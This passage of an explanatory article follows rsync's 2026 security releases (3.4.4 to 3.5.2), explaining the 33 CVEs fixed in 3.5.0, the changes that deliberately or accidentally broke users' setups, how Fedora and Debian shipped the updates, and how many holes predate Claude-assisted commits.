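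The update reached Fedora 43 on 26 June and Fedora 44 on 16 July, according to Red Hat Bugzilla's *rsync-3.4.4 is available* (2026). It also contained the six security fixes from May, so Fedora 44 users seem to have waited eight weeks for them. When a security release introduces regressions, distributors hold it back, and the vulnerabilities it fixes remain unpatched for longer.

AlmaLinux's *import UBI rsync-3.4.4-1.el10_2* updates the AlmaLinux 10 package from 3.4.1 with six patches to 3.4.4 with one. *Fix CVE-2026-29518* instead keeps an old version and adds individual security patches, along with Tridgell's later corrections to them.

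### A larger team for 3.5.0

Tridgell announced 3.5.0 on 12 August, US Pacific time, when it was already 13 August in Europe. He had sent distributors patches for 3.2.7 and 3.4.1 the week before, which gave them a head start (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*).

In the rsync change log, Tridgell thanks six people who had joined the project's administrators: Zen Dodd, Omar Elsayed, Will Sergeant, Paul Mackerras, Aleksa Sarai and Leonid Bugaev. They sorted security reports, wrote tests and reviewed proposed changes. Elsayed and Sergeant had reported faults that Tridgell fixed in the spring, and Mackerras had co-written the 1996 paper. Sarai, who goes by cyphar, wrote `openat2` and had criticised the May code in detail.

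Tridgell now had colleagues who knew the subject, including one of his most knowledgeable critics. This was the best available answer to the complaint that one person couldn't review so much code. It is unclear how many of the commits they read, but he wrote that the volume of security issues would have been "quite overwhelming" without help.

Some of that help came from outside the team. Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits, a security company, supplied many tests and reports through a programme called Patch the Planet. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who had described the sudden improvement in AI reports, gave advice and reported five security holes found by fuzzing, which means sending a program large amounts of malformed data to see what breaks.

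Each of the 33 fixes comes with a test that fails on the old code. These tests are good evidence that the holes are closed, but they don't guard against the kind of mistake made in 3.4.3. The commit that broke Ana's backups also came with tests, but none checked that she could still use `../01`.

### What the holes allowed

Of the 33 holes, one is rated critical, 17 high and 15 medium. The table uses the change log's groups, except that it combines two groups of memory errors.

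| Group | Holes | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Symlinks that lead rsync to the wrong file or directory | 11 | High |
| rrsync, a script that limits what a remote user can do | 1 | High |
| Daemon protocol and users' identities | 5 | Critical |
| Command injection and memory errors | 8 | High |
| Overloaded daemons and faulty access rules | 6 | High |
| Attacks on clients | 2 | Medium |

The critical one, CVE-2026-53791, concerns servers behind a proxy, a computer that accepts connections and passes them on. Every connection appears to the server to come from the proxy, so the proxy can start each one with a short header giving the real client's address. An administrator turns this feature on with `proxy protocol = true`, but rsync used to accept the header from anybody.

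Suppose Ana's server is behind a proxy and admits only her laptop's address. Ben connects to the server directly and sends a header containing that address, so the server treats his connection as coming from her laptop. In version 3.5.0, rsync accepts such headers only from proxies that the administrator has listed.

CVE-2026-53803 allows a symlink attack that doesn't need split-second timing. Suppose the server runs rsync every night with administrator rights and keeps a log in a directory where Ben can create files. Ben replaces the log with a symlink to an important system file. That night, rsync adds its log entries to the system file. The change log gives the example of `authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that people can use to log in. Version 3.5.0 follows a symlink in the log's path only if its owner is the administrator or the user running rsync.

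CVE-2026-70453 lets an attacker slow rsync down by exploiting the block checksums it uses to find unchanged data. The attacker can pretend to have thousands of blocks with the same rough checksum, so the sender has to check all of them at every position in its file where that checksum comes up. With 10,000 such blocks and a file of 100 million bytes, the sender could have to make a trillion comparisons. A user called heyciao publicly reported the slowness as a performance problem in 2021. Stuart Inglis later recognised it as a security hole and limited how many blocks rsync checks at each position.

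### How many holes are older than Claude's work?

At least three of the 33 were in rsync before its first release with Claude-assisted commits. heyciao reported one in 2021. CVE-2026-70459, which crashes the process handling a connection, also affects versions 3.2.7, 3.4.0 and 3.4.1. CVE-2026-70461, a memory error, goes back to version 3.2.5 from 2022, according to another report in Red Hat's bug tracker.

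At least one vulnerability is newer. CVE-2026-70455 let a client make a daemon start hundreds of compression threads through an option that first appeared in 3.4.2. Only some of the commits in that release name Claude, so the version number doesn't show whether Claude helped write the option.

An exact count would require knowing which versions each of the other 29 affects. Many of these holes are in features that are years older than Claude, such as `--relative` and `hosts deny`, so most of the holes are probably old too, though a recent commit can put a new hole in an old feature.

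Even a complete count could mislead, as CVE-2026-53795 shows. It comes from a weakness that amluto had noticed in May's Claude-assisted functions for renaming and linking files, which passed any path beginning with a slash to the older, unprotected functions. Elsayed reported a way to use this to write files outside the intended directory, and the project rated the vulnerability as high severity. But rsync had no such protection for these operations before May, so the Claude-assisted commit had partly fixed an existing vulnerability.

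### Changes that broke things on purpose

Some of the fixes in 3.5.0 make rsync refuse things it used to allow. Samuel Henrique's notice for Debian users lists the ones most likely to cause trouble, and the table gives six of them.

| What people did before | What happens in 3.5.0 | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a backup directory, log or list of files through another user's symlink | rsync refuses the path | Replace the link, or use `--insecure-links` |
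| Used `--max-alloc=0` to remove a limit on memory requests | rsync rejects the option | Give a large number |
| Banned a computer by a name that the daemon couldn't look up | The daemon blocks computers it used to admit | Correct the name |
| Used `proxy protocol` without listing trusted proxies | The daemon rejects every connection | List them |
| Used rsync-ssl, with its default settings, on a server whose certificate has the wrong name | The connection fails | Install a correct certificate |
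| Supplied a list of files directly from another command | rsync can't find the list | Save the list in a file first |

The first change affects the most common setups. Suppose `/backup` on Ana's computer is a symlink to a second disk. Her backups continue as before if she or the administrator created the link, but if Ben created it from his own account, rsync won't use it because it cannot distinguish a helpful link from a malicious one.

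The `--insecure-links` option restores the old behaviour, but only for the copy of rsync that Ana runs herself. A daemon ignores it, because otherwise an attacker could turn off the protection by sending the option. An administrator who trusts everyone using a module can set `insecure links = yes` for that module.

All six rows are regressions in the simplest sense, that something worked before and fails now. The first five are announced incompatibilities, which the developers introduced knowingly because they judged the old behaviour dangerous. The sixth, the failure of `--exclude-from=<(command)`, was accidental. The shell passes the command's output to rsync through a temporary pipe, and the new path-checking code couldn't open such pipes. Debian called this a regression in its notice and pointed to a repair in progress.

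The difference may not matter to Ana on the morning her script fails, but it matters when judging the developers, because they chose the announced incompatibilities and overlooked the accidental ones. Issue #915 is a hard case. Tridgell deliberately banned `..` and tested the ban, but it belongs with the accidents because he didn't announce that it would break people's backups, and he later repaired it.

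### Debian stops patching its old versions

Debian had patched its existing versions, 3.2.7 and 3.4.1, in May (*DSA-6282-1*), but it later moved to 3.5.0. Henrique (2026) uploaded the new version to unstable, Debian's development branch, on 16 August, with three patches for known regressions. By late November, Debian listed 3.5.0 for its current stable release, trixie, and as a security update for the previous one, bookworm.

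Bookworm users went from a version first published in 2022 to one from August 2026, including all the Claude-assisted commits made in between. Debian could instead have used the patches Tridgell had supplied for 3.2.7. The most likely reason it didn't is that backporting 33 fixes, many of them to closely connected code, was riskier than adopting a complete release. People who don't receive bookworm's security updates still have 3.2.7, which Debian's *CVE-2026-53785* lists as vulnerable.

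Fedora moved much faster than it had in June, shipping version 3.5.0 in both of its current releases by 27 August, two weeks after publication. The distributors evidently trusted 3.5.0 more than 3.4.3, though they also had more vulnerabilities to fix.

### Versions 3.5.1 and 3.5.2

Users found regressions in 3.5.0, and version 3.5.1 fixed several of them in September. According to Linuxiac, people could again supply lists through a pipe and copy from paths that pass through a symlinked directory. Version 3.5.1 distinguishes between links in a path the user requests and links that rsync comes across while searching directories. If Ana's `photos` directory is a link to another disk and she asks for `photos/june`, she has chosen that path herself. An attacker is more likely to have planted a link that rsync finds during its search.

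This was at least the third time since January 2025 that a security fix had blocked legitimate paths, after #715 and #915, and the wider testing had not prevented it. Still, these faults seem milder than those in 3.4.3, because they stop a script with an error, whereas a backup that quietly fills the disk can go unnoticed for weeks.

Version 3.5.1 also accepted `--max-alloc=0` again, reversing an announced incompatibility. Zero now selects the highest limit rsync allows instead of removing the limit, as it once did, so old scripts work without reopening the hole.

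Version 3.5.2, the newest release as of early December, followed in the first days of November. It closed CVE-2026-119741, another way to overload a server through its checksums. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Open-source file sync tool rsync 3.5.2 fixes a CPU exhaustion flaw* that an attacker sends rough checksums that match the server's file at one position after another, together with reliable checksums that never match. The server therefore has to do the slower calculation each time. A few connections can use up the processor, and on a public server the attacker doesn't need an account. The flaw affects every version up to 3.5.1, so it is also older than Claude's work on rsync.

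Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.2 Fixes Security Vulnerability, Improves Interrupted Transfers* (2026) reports a related repair. When many blocks had identical checksums, rsync could reach its search limit before finding a matching block, and so send data the receiver already had. Large disk images are prone to this because they often contain long stretches of zeros. The limit is almost certainly the one Inglis added in 3.5.0 to close heyciao's hole. If so, the fix also affected ordinary users, and the project needed two more releases to correct the problem.

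### Is Claude still involved?

The project's announcements and its release notes for 3.5.0 contain no policy on AI. The new administrators helped write guidelines, but these are for deciding whether a reported fault is a security hole or expected behaviour.

AI companies still had some part in the work. The change log credits Casal with reporting, fixing and testing the compression-thread hole "in collaboration with OpenAI". It doesn't mention Claude, but that proves little, because it mostly credits the people who reported or fixed each fault and leaves out the co-author lines in commits. Anyone with a copy of rsync's source history can list the commits since 3.4.3 that name Claude:

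```
git log --oneline -i --grep="Co-Authored-By: Claude" v3.4.3..v3.5.2
```

The result would show whether Tridgell kept crediting Claude after the outrage. If the credits became rarer, it would be hard to tell whether he was using Claude less or just disclosing it less often.

The later releases also provide more data for the comparison in *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*. Purslane had accepted that the critics might look right five releases later, and by December there had been four. But repeating the June method would count some reports about 3.5.0 as bugs when they were complaints about changes the developers had made on purpose. Any improvement might also come from the larger team's extra reviewers rather than from a change in how Tridgell used AI.
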